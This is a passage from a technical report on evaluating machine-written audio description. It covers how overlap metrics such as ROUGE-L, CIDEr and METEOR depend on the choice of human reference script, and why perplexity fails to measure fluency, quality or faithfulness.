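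### National styles

Some of the variation between describers depends on the country. *Comparing British and American Audio Description of Movies* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) covers 207 films that have a professional track from each country. The American script for a film averages 7,054 tokens and the British one 5,671, although both narrators speak at about the same speed. American describers talk over dialogue and music more often. They also use characters' names about 449 times per film, compared with 341 in the British scripts.

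Because of this difference in length, an average British script could get a ROUGE-L of at most 0.89 against the American one.

British describers also use more passives and more verbs in the "is standing" form than American describers, and they are more willing to interpret what they see, which the American guidelines forbid. For one moment in *Oppenheimer*, the British script has "Oppenheimer is standing at the lectern" and the American has "Oppenheimer stands at a lectern". Two descriptions are unlikely to be closer in meaning, yet their ROUGE-L is 0.55. The score is 0.22 for another scene, in which the British describer has Oppenheimer see a torch shining on parked cars and the American has him notice someone with a flashlight who is checking a car and taking a note.

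During the film's nuclear test, only the British script mentions that Kistiakowsky's mouth is open, and only the American one mentions Teller's sharp breath. Both describe Lawrence standing outside a car, but he appears in the first sentence of the American passage and the seventh of the British one. A system could reasonably follow either script, but its overlap score would depend on which one the researcher had.

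*Oppenheimer* also shows why researchers need to check that two scripts are independent. The British version quoted above is the BBC's own description, written for broadcast. The officially released British track appears to be an edited copy of the American one. In a scene where Lawrence hands Frank a bottle in a tent, the BBC's script has a ROUGE-L of 0.43 with the American version, while the edited copy scores roughly 0.7. Anyone who treated the edited copy as an independent script would greatly overestimate how well describers agree.

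### References that are flawed or out of reach

A system that sees only one clip may lack the information it needs to match even a good reference. In *Movie101v2*, Yue and colleagues showed clips to annotators, who judged that 41.8% required the earlier plot for an accurate narration, 23.4% information about the characters, 16.8% the dialogue and 14.7% the sound. Only about a third of the clips could be narrated accurately without any of the four.

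A system can raise its ROUGE-L score by guessing in such cases. Suppose the reference is "Anna burns her father's letter", and nothing in the clip shows who wrote it. A system that doesn't guess writes "Anna burns a letter" and scores 0.67. One that guesses wrongly and writes "Anna burns her husband's letter" scores 0.80. If all systems receive the same clip, missing context may lower their scores about equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking is less reliable if one system guesses more often than the others or also receives a plot summary.

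References can also contain transcription errors, because researchers rarely have the describer's written script and instead run speech recognition on the soundtrack. For *REFRAMED*, a film post-production company transcribed ten films by hand, and Sterner and colleagues used these transcripts to check the ones in MAD-v2-eval, an evaluation set that many AD researchers have used. The word error rate, which is the number of missing, wrong and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, was 22.1%. Most of the errors were omissions, with about one spoken word in six missing.

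With errors in the reference at these rates, a system that reproduced the describer's words exactly would get a ROUGE-L of about 0.85 instead of 1. If the errors are spread evenly, that loss is small compared with the differences between describers. But some moments have no usable reference if whole sentences are missing.

Errors in names may do more damage, because listeners rely on names to follow a story and CIDEr gives extra weight to rare words. The speech recogniser behind another common collection, CMD-AD, got 22.3% of character names wrong when it had no list of names. Kala and colleagues used the same recogniser, and in one of their transcripts of *Back to the Future*, the bully Biff becomes "The young Beth". A system that correctly wrote "Biff" would get no credit for it. Such errors also mean that the CIDEr of 37.3 somewhat understates how well the two human tracks agree.

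Some collections are less noisy. Yue and colleagues found textual mistakes in 3.7% of the 300 new narrations they checked, and no mismatched names. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated their English references from Chinese. Human raters gave the translations 4.56 out of 5, so the meaning is probably sound, but word overlap with these references partly measures how closely a system's phrasing resembles GPT-3.5's.

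### Scoring a professional as if they were a system

Human scripts differ so much that, in a single gap, a professional can score no better than a machine. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the twelve seconds of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* in which Moody arrives at the feast.

| Script | Against the American reference | Against the British reference |
|---|---|---|
| British professional | 0.17 | |
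| American professional | | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.11 | 0.07 |

With the American script as the reference, Qwen 3.5 gets the same ROUGE-L score as the British professional, even though its script wrongly has Moody sit down. Qwen's script shares the words "the", "eye", "he", "the" and "to" with the reference, where the matching "eye" is part of the name Mad Eye Moody. The two professionals share words such as "Moody", "eye" and "Harry", but ROUGE-L gives these no more weight than "the". With the British script as the reference, Qwen no longer scores higher than Gemini.

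Results over a whole film are very different, and they are the best evidence for overlap scores. Sterner and colleagues took three independent professional scripts for one film, *Priscilla*, and scored the third as if a system had written it, using the other two as references.

They also compared whole gaps in the dialogue rather than single sentences, matching all of a script's descriptions within a gap against all the reference descriptions in the same gap. A describer can then put a detail at the start or the end of the gap without losing credit. About 90% of the professional descriptions in their test films fit into such gaps. They dropped gaps that have no reference description, and calculated CIDEr only for gaps under 20 seconds because CIDEr handles long texts badly. As a lower limit, they filled the gaps with descriptions picked at random from other films.

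| Script | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Third professional | 51.4 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| Shot-by-Shot | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| Random descriptions | 1.3 | 4.4 |

Gemini and Qwen received the film in ten-minute pieces, which gave better results than the whole film at once. Shot-by-Shot, an earlier AD system, was given the positions of the descriptions. The best system's score is only about a quarter of the way from random text to the professional on METEOR, and about a third of the way on CIDEr. Premise 2 therefore holds in a weaker form, since two good scripts resemble each other much more than a good script resembles current machine output, at least when averaged over a film.

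The professional scores well above the best system even with a single reference. Their METEOR scores are 16.5 and 6.7 with only the American reference, and 18.0 and 7.2 with only the British one. The larger unit of comparison and the averaging over many gaps probably contribute more to this result than the second reference does. The professional is also well ahead on the same paper's other measures, including a test based on questions about the narration.

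The professional's scores come from one film, though, while the systems' scores are averages over as many as ten. Describers may find *Priscilla* easy to agree on, which could explain some of the difference between 51.4 and 19.0, but probably not all of it. The test did not include ROUGE-L, which may be less sensitive than CIDEr because it weights all words equally.

Researchers usually want to tell two machines apart, which is also harder than telling a professional from a machine. CIDEr ranks Shot-by-Shot above Qwen 3.5, but METEOR ranks them the other way round.

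### Adding more references

Few films have three human scripts, so the evidence on larger numbers of references comes from summaries. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three collections in which several people had summarised each document. They scored each human summary against the others for the same document, and the average ROUGE-L was 0.29, 0.27 and 0.25 in the three collections. A researcher might conclude from such scores that a system needed work, but these are the scores of the human summaries that systems are measured against.

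The choice of reference can also change which system scores highest. The researchers drew one human summary per document at random, ranked the systems by their scores against it, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In two of the collections, ROUGE and BLEU each produced rankings that agreed only weakly or moderately from one draw to another, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. METEOR's rankings were much more stable, although it is also a fairly simple word-matching score. In the third collection, all the metrics gave stable rankings, perhaps because its 75-character limit on summaries leaves little room for variation.

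More references made the rankings steadier, but how much depends on how a researcher combines the scores. A researcher can keep only the score against the most similar reference, so that a script in the British style is not penalised for differing from an American reference. With this method, on the collection of news articles with 20 systems, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging the scores over all the references gave more stable rankings, but it favours a script that is moderately similar to every reference over one that closely follows a single good reference.

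Chan, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation*, argue against keeping only the best match. They say it works if references differ through noise, but ignores differences that carry information, such as those between people's descriptions of the same scene. Their alternative compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones to see whether a model produces a similar range of descriptions. This is useful for studying a model but less useful for choosing a narration, because a listener hears only one script.

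Stable rankings can still be wrong, so Casola and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings. For 16 systems built before today's large language models, adding references brought the scores for single summaries closer to the ratings. For four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, adding references either made no difference or slightly weakened an already weak match between scores and ratings. The two tests used different documents and raters, and the second covered only four models, so the difference in results may not be due to the models alone.

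The human ratings suggest that this may be because Claude writes summaries as well as the people who supplied the references. Three raters scored the language models' summaries alongside the human references for 48 documents, without knowing which were which. Claude's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, and the human ones 4.54. Claude was also slightly ahead on fluency and relevance, and level on consistency with the document. When a system writes as well as the reference writers, greater similarity to their summaries does not necessarily mean a better summary, even with ten references.

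## Perplexity and why predictable text is not always good text

Treating lower perplexity as better relies on Premise 4, that good narration is predictable to a language model. The premise is partly true, because garbled text is hard to predict. But text can also be too predictable, and human writing is usually harder for language models to predict than machine writing.

### Computing perplexity

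A language model works through a text one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprise of the token that actually follows is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a certain token has a surprise of 0 and an unlikely one has a large surprise. Perplexity averages the surprise over the m tokens of the text and then undoes the logarithm:

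Perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the five tokens of "Anna burns the letter."

| Token | Anna | burns | the | letter | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Surprise | 4.61 | 3.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.92 |

The surprises add up to 12.43, which is 2.49 per token, and exp(2.49) is about 12. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at each step.

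Perplexity also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Another model might split "Anna" and "letter" into two tokens each but give the whole sentence the same probability. It would then average the same 12.43 over seven tokens and get a lower perplexity, 5.9, without predicting the sentence any better.

### Three quantities with one name

Papers use "perplexity" for three measurements. In one, researchers run the narration system's own model over human-written scripts, as Yue and colleagues did, and record how well it predicts them. The result could show how much the model has learned about how describers write.

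Researchers usually measure a generated script's perplexity with a model that did not write it. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as the mainstream choice. This measurement could show whether the script reads like ordinary fluent text. Researchers still use perplexity to check generated text. For example, *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of three criteria for judging a method that pushes a model towards certain words to leave a hidden statistical mark.

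A researcher can also give the scoring model the source along with the script. If a model that has processed the film raises the probability of "burns" from 0.02 to 0.6 and leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged, the perplexity of the sentence falls from 12.0 to 6.1. The drop measures how much the film helped to predict the words. Of the three measurements, only this one could show whether a generated script fits its source, but it requires a model that understands films or long papers well, and that model's mistakes will affect the score.

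### A system that produces noise 99% of the time

A system can predict human scripts very well and still write badly. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain why in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, using an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. The argument is about images, but it applies equally to text.

Take a good narration system and change it so that it makes a random choice before each script. With a probability of 1% it writes as before, and with a probability of 99% it prints random tokens. Let p(x) be the probability that the good system gives to a human script x, and q(x) the probability that the noise generator gives to it. Then the changed system satisfies:

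ln[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ ln[0.01 p(x)] = ln p(x) − ln 100

The change therefore adds at most ln 100, or about 4.61, to the negative log-likelihood of the whole script. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 per token, which raises a perplexity of 18 to only 18.1, even though 99 of every 100 scripts from this system would be useless.

The penalty is small because the test supplies a human script. After a few words of it, noise is a very unlikely explanation, so the changed system's predictions become almost identical to the good system's. When the system writes its own script, it has no human text to steer it away from the noise. The argument is weaker for short texts. If the test covers only one 40-token gap in the dialogue, the same penalty could raise the perplexity from 18 to 20.2, which a researcher might notice.

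Theis and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a system memorises good examples and reproduces them. Its output would look excellent, but its perplexity on new human scripts would be very high because it would assign them almost no probability.

Nobody would build either system, so the argument proves only that low perplexity on human scripts doesn't guarantee good output. Among models of the same kind and training, lower perplexity may still accompany better output. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment in which image models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers, although it used small image patches and similarly trained models.

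In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) later found related problems in the kind of model that now writes narration. They proved that if a model of a common type copies one endlessly long string of 0s and 1s correctly and with near certainty, it must copy some other strings wrongly even though its perplexity on them is close to the minimum. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on a long row of 0s and on the same row ending in a 1. As the rows grew longer, the model became less able to reproduce the final 1, but the perplexities of the two rows moved closer together because perplexity averages over all the tokens, and most of them were easy to predict.

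### Repetition, length and a missing full stop

Scoring the finished script with an outside model, the usual way to measure perplexity, has different faults. Wang and colleagues tested this method on 2,786 passages from carefully selected Wikipedia articles, which should do well. They computed the perplexity of each passage with a large version of GPT-2, then damaged the passages by repeating their last few tokens.

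| Change to the passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last ten tokens repeated once | 36 | 2% |
| Last ten tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating the last ten tokens 12 times damaged every passage but lowered its perplexity, which should have risen if it measured quality. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the model assigns a high probability to its recurrence, so each new copy adds tokens with almost no surprise. In the Anna example, if the model gave each token of a second "Anna burns the letter." a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would drop from 12.0 to 3.7. Premise 5, that whatever makes narration bad makes it less predictable, also fails here.

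The averages exaggerate the size of the effect. The standard deviation for the original passages was 3,546, so a few extreme values must account for much of the 412. The second row has the same problem, since its average fell although the scores of most passages rose. The last column is better evidence, and it clearly shows the effect of heavy repetition.

Punctuation has a large effect on perplexity. On a slightly different selection of the passages, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and deleting all punctuation raised it to 690. A full stop at the end of a complete sentence is easy to predict, so it lowers the sentence's perplexity. Removing it from "Anna burns the letter." raises the perplexity from 12.0 to 17.8, though a person reading the script would hardly care about the change.

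Short texts also tend to score worse than long ones, because their first tokens have little context and make up a larger share of the text. Most of the passages under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and the values became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately and 60.6 together. This is a serious problem for audio description, since the scripts for the *Goblet of Fire* gap had 21 to 35 words, which is in the unstable range. If a researcher scores each gap on its own, a system that writes short descriptions will probably look less fluent than one that fills the time.

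All these results come from a model that was already old in 2022. Newer models give lower perplexities, but repetitive text still scores better. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to score two explanations of why a program had rated a loan applicant a good credit risk. One was a list that introduced each factor with nearly the same phrase, such as "The second most important feature is". The other was a connected account of how the applicant's age and other factors outweighed the size of the loan. The list had a perplexity of 4.65 and the connected account 15.10.

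Measured after each added sentence, the list's perplexity began at 491, far above the other text's 118, but was the lower of the two from the third sentence on. This is only one pair of texts, but narration systems face a similar choice. A script that begins every description with "We see" would have the same perplexity advantage as the list.

### Why human writing is more surprising

If lower perplexity meant better writing, the best text would be the text to which a language model assigns the highest probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed what such text looks like in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of web documents using several decoding methods, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, and then scored the passages with the same model.

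Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, here 16, and looks for the most probable complete text. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, also draws at random, but only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 95%.

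| Text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.7% |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.4% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.2% |

By the usual rule that lower perplexity is better, beam search scored best by a wide margin. Yet one of its passages, about a study of unicorns, repeats the name of a Mexican university until the text ends. Pure sampling had the opposite problem and produced incoherent text, including an invented word for what seems to be a species of bird. The perplexity of text from nucleus sampling was closest to that of human text.

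The table also gives a realistic example of the mixture argument. Every machine passage came from the same GPT-2 model, which had a perplexity of 12.38 on human text. The quality of the passages depended on how the researchers picked the tokens, which this perplexity does not reflect.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people write less predictably because they avoid stating the obvious. A word the reader could have guessed conveys little. This applies strongly to audio description, where a describer may have room for 40 words and should use them for what the listener cannot work out from the sound. Moody's false eye lingering on Harry is worth mentioning partly because the listener could not have guessed it.

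Today's models rarely get stuck in loops, but their writing is still easier to predict than people's. *Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares human stories about 60 sequences of film images with stories about the same images by five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports the stories' perplexities, as computed by three of the five models. The ranges cover the different models' stories.

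| Scoring model | Human stories, short prompt | Human stories, long prompt | Model stories, short prompt | Model stories, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13.58 | 11.54 | 3.12–4.31 | 2.67–4.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.98 | 20.85 | 1.83–18.04 | 1.67–14.42 |
| InternVL3 | 11.44 | 10.30 | 2.41–5.93 | 3.39–5.05 |

The human stories have higher perplexity in every comparison, so treating lower perplexity as better would rank all five models above the people. Length could explain part of the difference under the short prompt, where the human stories averaged 76 words and the models' averaged 177. But the long prompt, which asked for more developed stories, brought the averages to 165 and 203 words, and two of the three scorers still gave the human stories about twice the models' highest perplexity or more.

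These figures don't prove that the human stories were better. Ilinykh and colleagues gave them the highest overall coherence score, 0.50 against 0.32 to 0.45 for the models under the short prompt, but the score came from automatic measures, not readers. Some parts of the score rise when a text changes topic or varies how its passages connect, which may also make the text harder to predict.

Low perplexity may partly indicate that a machine wrote the text. Chang and colleagues explain that one family of AI-text detectors relies on how uncertain a language model is about the text. If low perplexity is evidence of machine authorship, it is an odd standard for choosing the best narration, especially when one of the candidates is a human script.

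### A typical amount of information

A more plausible version of premise 4 is that good text is neither too predictable nor too surprising. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) state this precisely in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They measure the information in a text y as I(y) = −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability that a model gives to the whole text. The model's entropy, H(q), is the average of I(y) over texts drawn from the model. They hypothesize that text seems human when I(y) is close to H(q). Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

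They trained GPT-2 on short stories and used several methods to generate continuations of writing prompts. Five people then rated each of 200 stories per method for fluency and naturalness. They computed both the information content of each story, I(y), and the model's entropy, H(q), given the prompt, so their measure is close to source-conditioned perplexity. Stories whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher on average than the others. The worst-rated stories mostly contained too little information, meaning they were too predictable, which is the opposite of what the usual reading of perplexity predicts.

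Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) introduced *Mirostat*, a method for keeping generated text near a chosen perplexity. They describe a boredom trap, where text with very low perplexity repeats itself, and a confusion trap, where text with very high perplexity stops making sense. With GPT-2, repetition of whole sentences almost disappeared once the perplexity rose above about 6.

This suggests that researchers should measure how close a script's perplexity is to that of good human narration, not how low it is. That would flag both the repetitive loops from beam search, whose perplexity is too low, and the nonsense from pure sampling, whose perplexity is too high. But the right value would vary with the genre and the scoring model, and a bad script can still match it.

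### Scripts for *Friends*

An experiment with television scripts shows how badly text with human-like perplexity can read. For *Correspondence Between Perplexity Scores and Human Evaluation of Generated TV-Show Scripts*, a 2020 bachelor's thesis project at Delft University of Technology, Keukeleire, Viering and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 216 episodes of the sitcom *Friends* and generated scripts with a wide range of perplexities. They asked 226 people to rate eight of these scripts and two extracts from real episodes on scales from 0 to 10. The table gives the average rating for each pair of scripts.

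| Scripts | Perplexity | Creativity | Realism | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, low perplexity | 1.65 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Generated, chosen by hand as the best | 1.90 and 2.26 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Generated, close to real episodes | 5.22 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Generated, high perplexity | 7.85 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Real episodes | 5.13 and 5.85 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The best perplexity for generated scripts depended on which quality people were rating. They rated scripts with a perplexity of about 2 highest for realism and coherence, and those at 5.22 highest for creativity. The model also produced scripts with a perplexity below 1.65, but the researchers left them out because they only repeated one to five words.

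The scripts in the third and last rows have nearly the same perplexity, but the real ones scored 8.0 for coherence and the generated ones 2.4. In one generated script, Ross shows Rachel an "actor card" and says that she is Phoebe. Perplexity penalizes an unlikely word equally whether a scriptwriter chose it to make a joke work or random sampling produced it.

Some raters may have recognised the real scenes, one of which opens the first episode. But people who had never watched *Friends* also preferred the real scripts, rating their coherence at about 7.2, against 2.8 for the generated scripts of similar perplexity.

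The study has other weaknesses. It used only two scripts at each level, and the model that wrote the generated scripts also scored them. The study also calculated perplexity by raising 2 to the power of the model's loss, but GPT-2's usual software reports loss in natural logarithms, which requires raising e to that power instead. If the study's loss was in natural logarithms, the score of 5.22 should be about 11, although the order of the scripts would stay the same. A current model would write far better scripts at any perplexity, so the ratings reflect the quality of generated scripts in 2020. The problem of telling a deliberate surprise from a random one doesn't depend on the age of the model.

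### Where perplexity still works

Perplexity is still useful for its original purpose, comparing how well language models predict the same text. A developer can check whether extra training on professional scripts has helped by computing the model's perplexity on scripts it has not seen, before and after that training. Both measurements must use the same scripts, split into tokens the same way.

A model with lower, and therefore better, perplexity can still be right less often. With the formula that Veličković and colleagues use for choices between two options, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65. A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of 2.00, because its rare but confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply.

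High perplexity can also help to find garbled or incoherent text. The *Friends* scripts with the highest perplexity had the lowest ratings for realism and coherence. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) measured the perplexity of the same sentence after two stories, one that it fitted and one that made it incoherent. All the models tested gave the sentence higher perplexity after the second story. Using the same sentence avoids the effects of length and punctuation.

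Cedro and Martens use a similar idea to measure whether a text depends on its order. They shuffle the sentences and calculate how much the perplexity rises:

Continuous Structure Rate = (shuffled perplexity − original perplexity) / original perplexity

Shuffling the sentences raised the perplexity of the connected explanation of the credit decision from 15.10 to 22.89, a rate of 0.52, and that of the list from 4.65 to 6.49, a rate of 0.40. The connected text therefore ranks first by this measure, whereas it ranked second by plain perplexity. A narration whose sentences could come in any order should get a low rate. The measure still needs to be tested against listeners' opinions.

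For single sentences, probability tracks human judgement fairly well once a researcher corrects for length. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues in which people rated how natural sentences sounded, some of them damaged by machine translation. The length-adjusted probabilities from several open models had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 with the ratings. Asking the models directly for a rating worked better for most of them, and one that reached 0.72 through its probabilities reached 0.88 when asked. Earlier researchers also corrected for word frequency, since a sentence with a rare name in it is improbable without being badly written. Their score, SLOR, is:

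SLOR = (ln P(S) − ln P_u(S)) / |S|

Here P(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, P_u(S) is the probability based only on how common its words are, and |S| is its length. SLOR would penalize the name "Dumbledore" much less than perplexity would.

Some incoherent text goes undetected because it resembles something earlier in the passage. *When Context Misleads* (2026) studied words such as "again", which imply that something has happened before. Suppose a narration mentions Anna burning a letter, then says that Tom, who has never burned one, "burns a letter again". The sentence doesn't make sense, but the earlier burning makes it seem more natural. In the experiments, misleading context of this kind led the models to assign higher probabilities to incoherent text, and people are prone to the same illusion.

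An average over a whole film can also hide a short garbled passage. Suppose a 7,000-token script has a perplexity of 18, and then 20 of its tokens turn into gibberish with a surprise of 10 each. Its perplexity rises only to 18.4. A program that scored each sentence separately would find the gibberish easily, as long as it compared each sentence with others of similar length.

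## Faithfulness: why neither score reliably detects a false statement

Gibberish raises perplexity because its words are improbable, but a false statement in fluent English may consist of very probable words. This is the main problem with the premise that whatever makes narration bad also makes it less predictable (premise 5). ROUGE-L has a different weakness, because it compares the narration with a human script rather than with the film or paper. A more direct method is to split the narration into claims and check each against the source, although the programs that do this also make mistakes.

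### Faithful, true and complete

A narration can be true without being faithful, because faithfulness depends only on what the source supports. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studies one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but it doesn't give the year of the election. A summary that mentions the 2016 election is therefore correct but not faithful. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are true and improve the summary. A narration can also be faithful but false, if it repeats a mistake in a research paper.

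Unfaithful statements come in two kinds. Intrinsic errors misrepresent something in the source, as when one system described Goldsmith's rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. Extrinsic errors add something the source doesn't contain, as when another system changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel.

Faithfulness also differs from coverage, which is how much of the important content a narration conveys. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) treats faithfulness as a form of precision and coverage as a form of recall, and reports that metrics for one do not measure the other. For example, "A man enters the hall" may be faithful to a scene but leave out what a listener needs to know.

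Inference makes the boundary between faithful and false statements less clear. If a woman on screen slams a door, a describer may reasonably write that she is angry. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) includes instructions for checking summaries of novels, which count reasonable conclusions from the text as faithful. Some stories also leave questions open on purpose. *Inception* ends before the audience can see whether a spinning top falls, so a narration that says it falls is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) gives a separate label, "ambiguous", to claims that readers of a story can disagree about.

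### A likely falsehood and a surprising truth

The outside model that scores a script is normally not given the source, so perplexity reflects only how likely the words are in general.

Suppose a paper reports that students who drank coffee before a memory test remembered fewer words than students who drank water, and a system narrates the result as "The coffee drinkers remembered more words." Most people expect coffee to help, so a language model trained on their writing probably gives "more" a higher probability than "fewer" at that point. Say the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.05. If the sentence has seven tokens and the other six have the same probabilities in both versions, the perplexity of the true version is higher by a factor of 8^(1/7), or about 1.35. The false sentence would then score better, with a perplexity of, for example, 12 against about 16 for the true one.

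This is a particular problem for talks about research, because papers often report unexpected results. It also affects films with plot twists. ROUGE-L does score the true version higher if the reference contains it, but the false one still scores 0.83 against "The coffee drinkers remembered fewer words".

### One wrong name in a thousand tokens

Even if a false word is less probable than the true one, the average can hide it. Take a script of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 18, and replace one name with a wrong one that is ten times less probable. If nothing else changes, the total surprise rises by ln 10, or 2.30, which is 0.0023 per token:

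18 × exp(2.30 / 1000) ≈ 18.04

In a script of 7,000 tokens, about the length of an American audio description, the perplexity would rise only to 18.006. The shorter script would need about 24 such names for its perplexity to rise from 18 to 19. Harmless differences easily change perplexity by more than that. In the experiment with film images, a longer prompt alone lowered the perplexity of human stories by about 2 under one scoring model.

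For a single 40-token gap, the same wrong name would raise the perplexity from 18 to 19.1. This increase is easier to see, but perplexity is unstable on short texts, so a researcher still could not tell an error from an unusual choice of words.

The calculation also assumes that the wrong name is much less probable than the right one, which may not be true. Gemini's script for *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* called Moody "Filch", the name of another character from the same films. If a system repeats a wrong name throughout a script, the repetitions may raise perplexity very little, because the scoring model gives a higher probability to a name that has already appeared.

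### Copying a string of bits

The averaging problem also affects the choice between narration models. A developer may keep whichever model has the lowest perplexity on human-written scripts, assuming that it will make the fewest mistakes. The proof by Veličković and colleagues that a model can copy a string wrongly despite a low perplexity counts against this assumption. In their task, a model reads a row of 0s and 1s, followed by a stop symbol, and has to write the same row. The proof works as follows:

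1. Take a long string, A, that the model copies correctly. At every position, it gives the right bit a probability clearly above one half.
2. Change one bit of A to make another string, B. The longer the strings are, the smaller the share of the input that differs.
3. A theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025 shows that when this share is small enough, the model's output probabilities hardly change. After reading B, the model therefore still gives each bit of A a probability above one half.
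4. The model always writes the most probable bit, so it writes A. This is a wrong copy of B.
5. The log-perplexity, which is the average surprise per token, contains one term for each bit. Only the term for the changed bit can differ much between A and B, and its share of the average shrinks as the strings grow. The log-perplexity for B therefore approaches the one for A.

Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and the model gives every bit of A a probability of 99.9%. The log-perplexity for A is then 0.001. If the model gives the changed bit of B a probability of only 0.1%, that bit has a surprise of 6.9, but the log-perplexity for B is still only 0.008. With 10,000 bits, the log-perplexity for B falls to 0.0017, even though the model still copies B wrongly.

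The proof assumes that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design of current language models, and that its way of representing word positions meets a mathematical condition that most common methods satisfy. The model must also be able to copy A at any length, give probabilities that never fall below some tiny minimum, and always choose the most probable bit. If it instead picks bits at random according to their probabilities, the argument still works when the strings are long enough and the chance of picking a wrong bit anywhere in A is small.

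Narration is not a copying task, and a real script may be too short for the theorem to apply. The proof also concerns a model's perplexity on correct text, so it does not directly apply to scoring a finished script. But its last step, in which averaging over many easy tokens hides one serious error, does apply to narration, as the wrong name showed.

### Confidence against accuracy

Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply even without a long average. In the formula that Veličković and colleagues use for choices between two options, a is the share of choices a model gets right and c is its confidence, which is the same every time:

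Log-perplexity = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is 80% accurate and 99% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.93. A model that is 70% accurate and 70% confident has 0.61, so a developer who picks the lower value will choose the model that makes more mistakes. At 99% confidence, each mistake has a surprise of 4.6, so the first model would have to be about 87% accurate to match the second model's log-perplexity.

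Too little confidence can also mislead a developer. A model that is 80% accurate but only 60% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.59. A model that is 75% accurate and 75% confident has a lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity of 0.56, even though it is right less often.

Real models are more confident about some choices than others, so Veličković and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. The training strings had up to 16 bits. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower log-perplexity were nearly always more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst log-perplexities.

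Developers could run into the same problem if they train a narration model on short clips and use it for whole films. But the experiment used a small artificial task, and its result for familiar lengths supports the ordinary use of perplexity, which is to compare models on text similar to their training data.

### Counting only the tokens that matter

One way to address the averaging problem is to average over fewer tokens. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, noticed that most tokens in a long document are easy to predict from the few sentences before them, so they reveal little about whether a model has understood the earlier pages. In one test, a model had to find a number in a long list and report it in a set phrase. Perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the answer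 did not.

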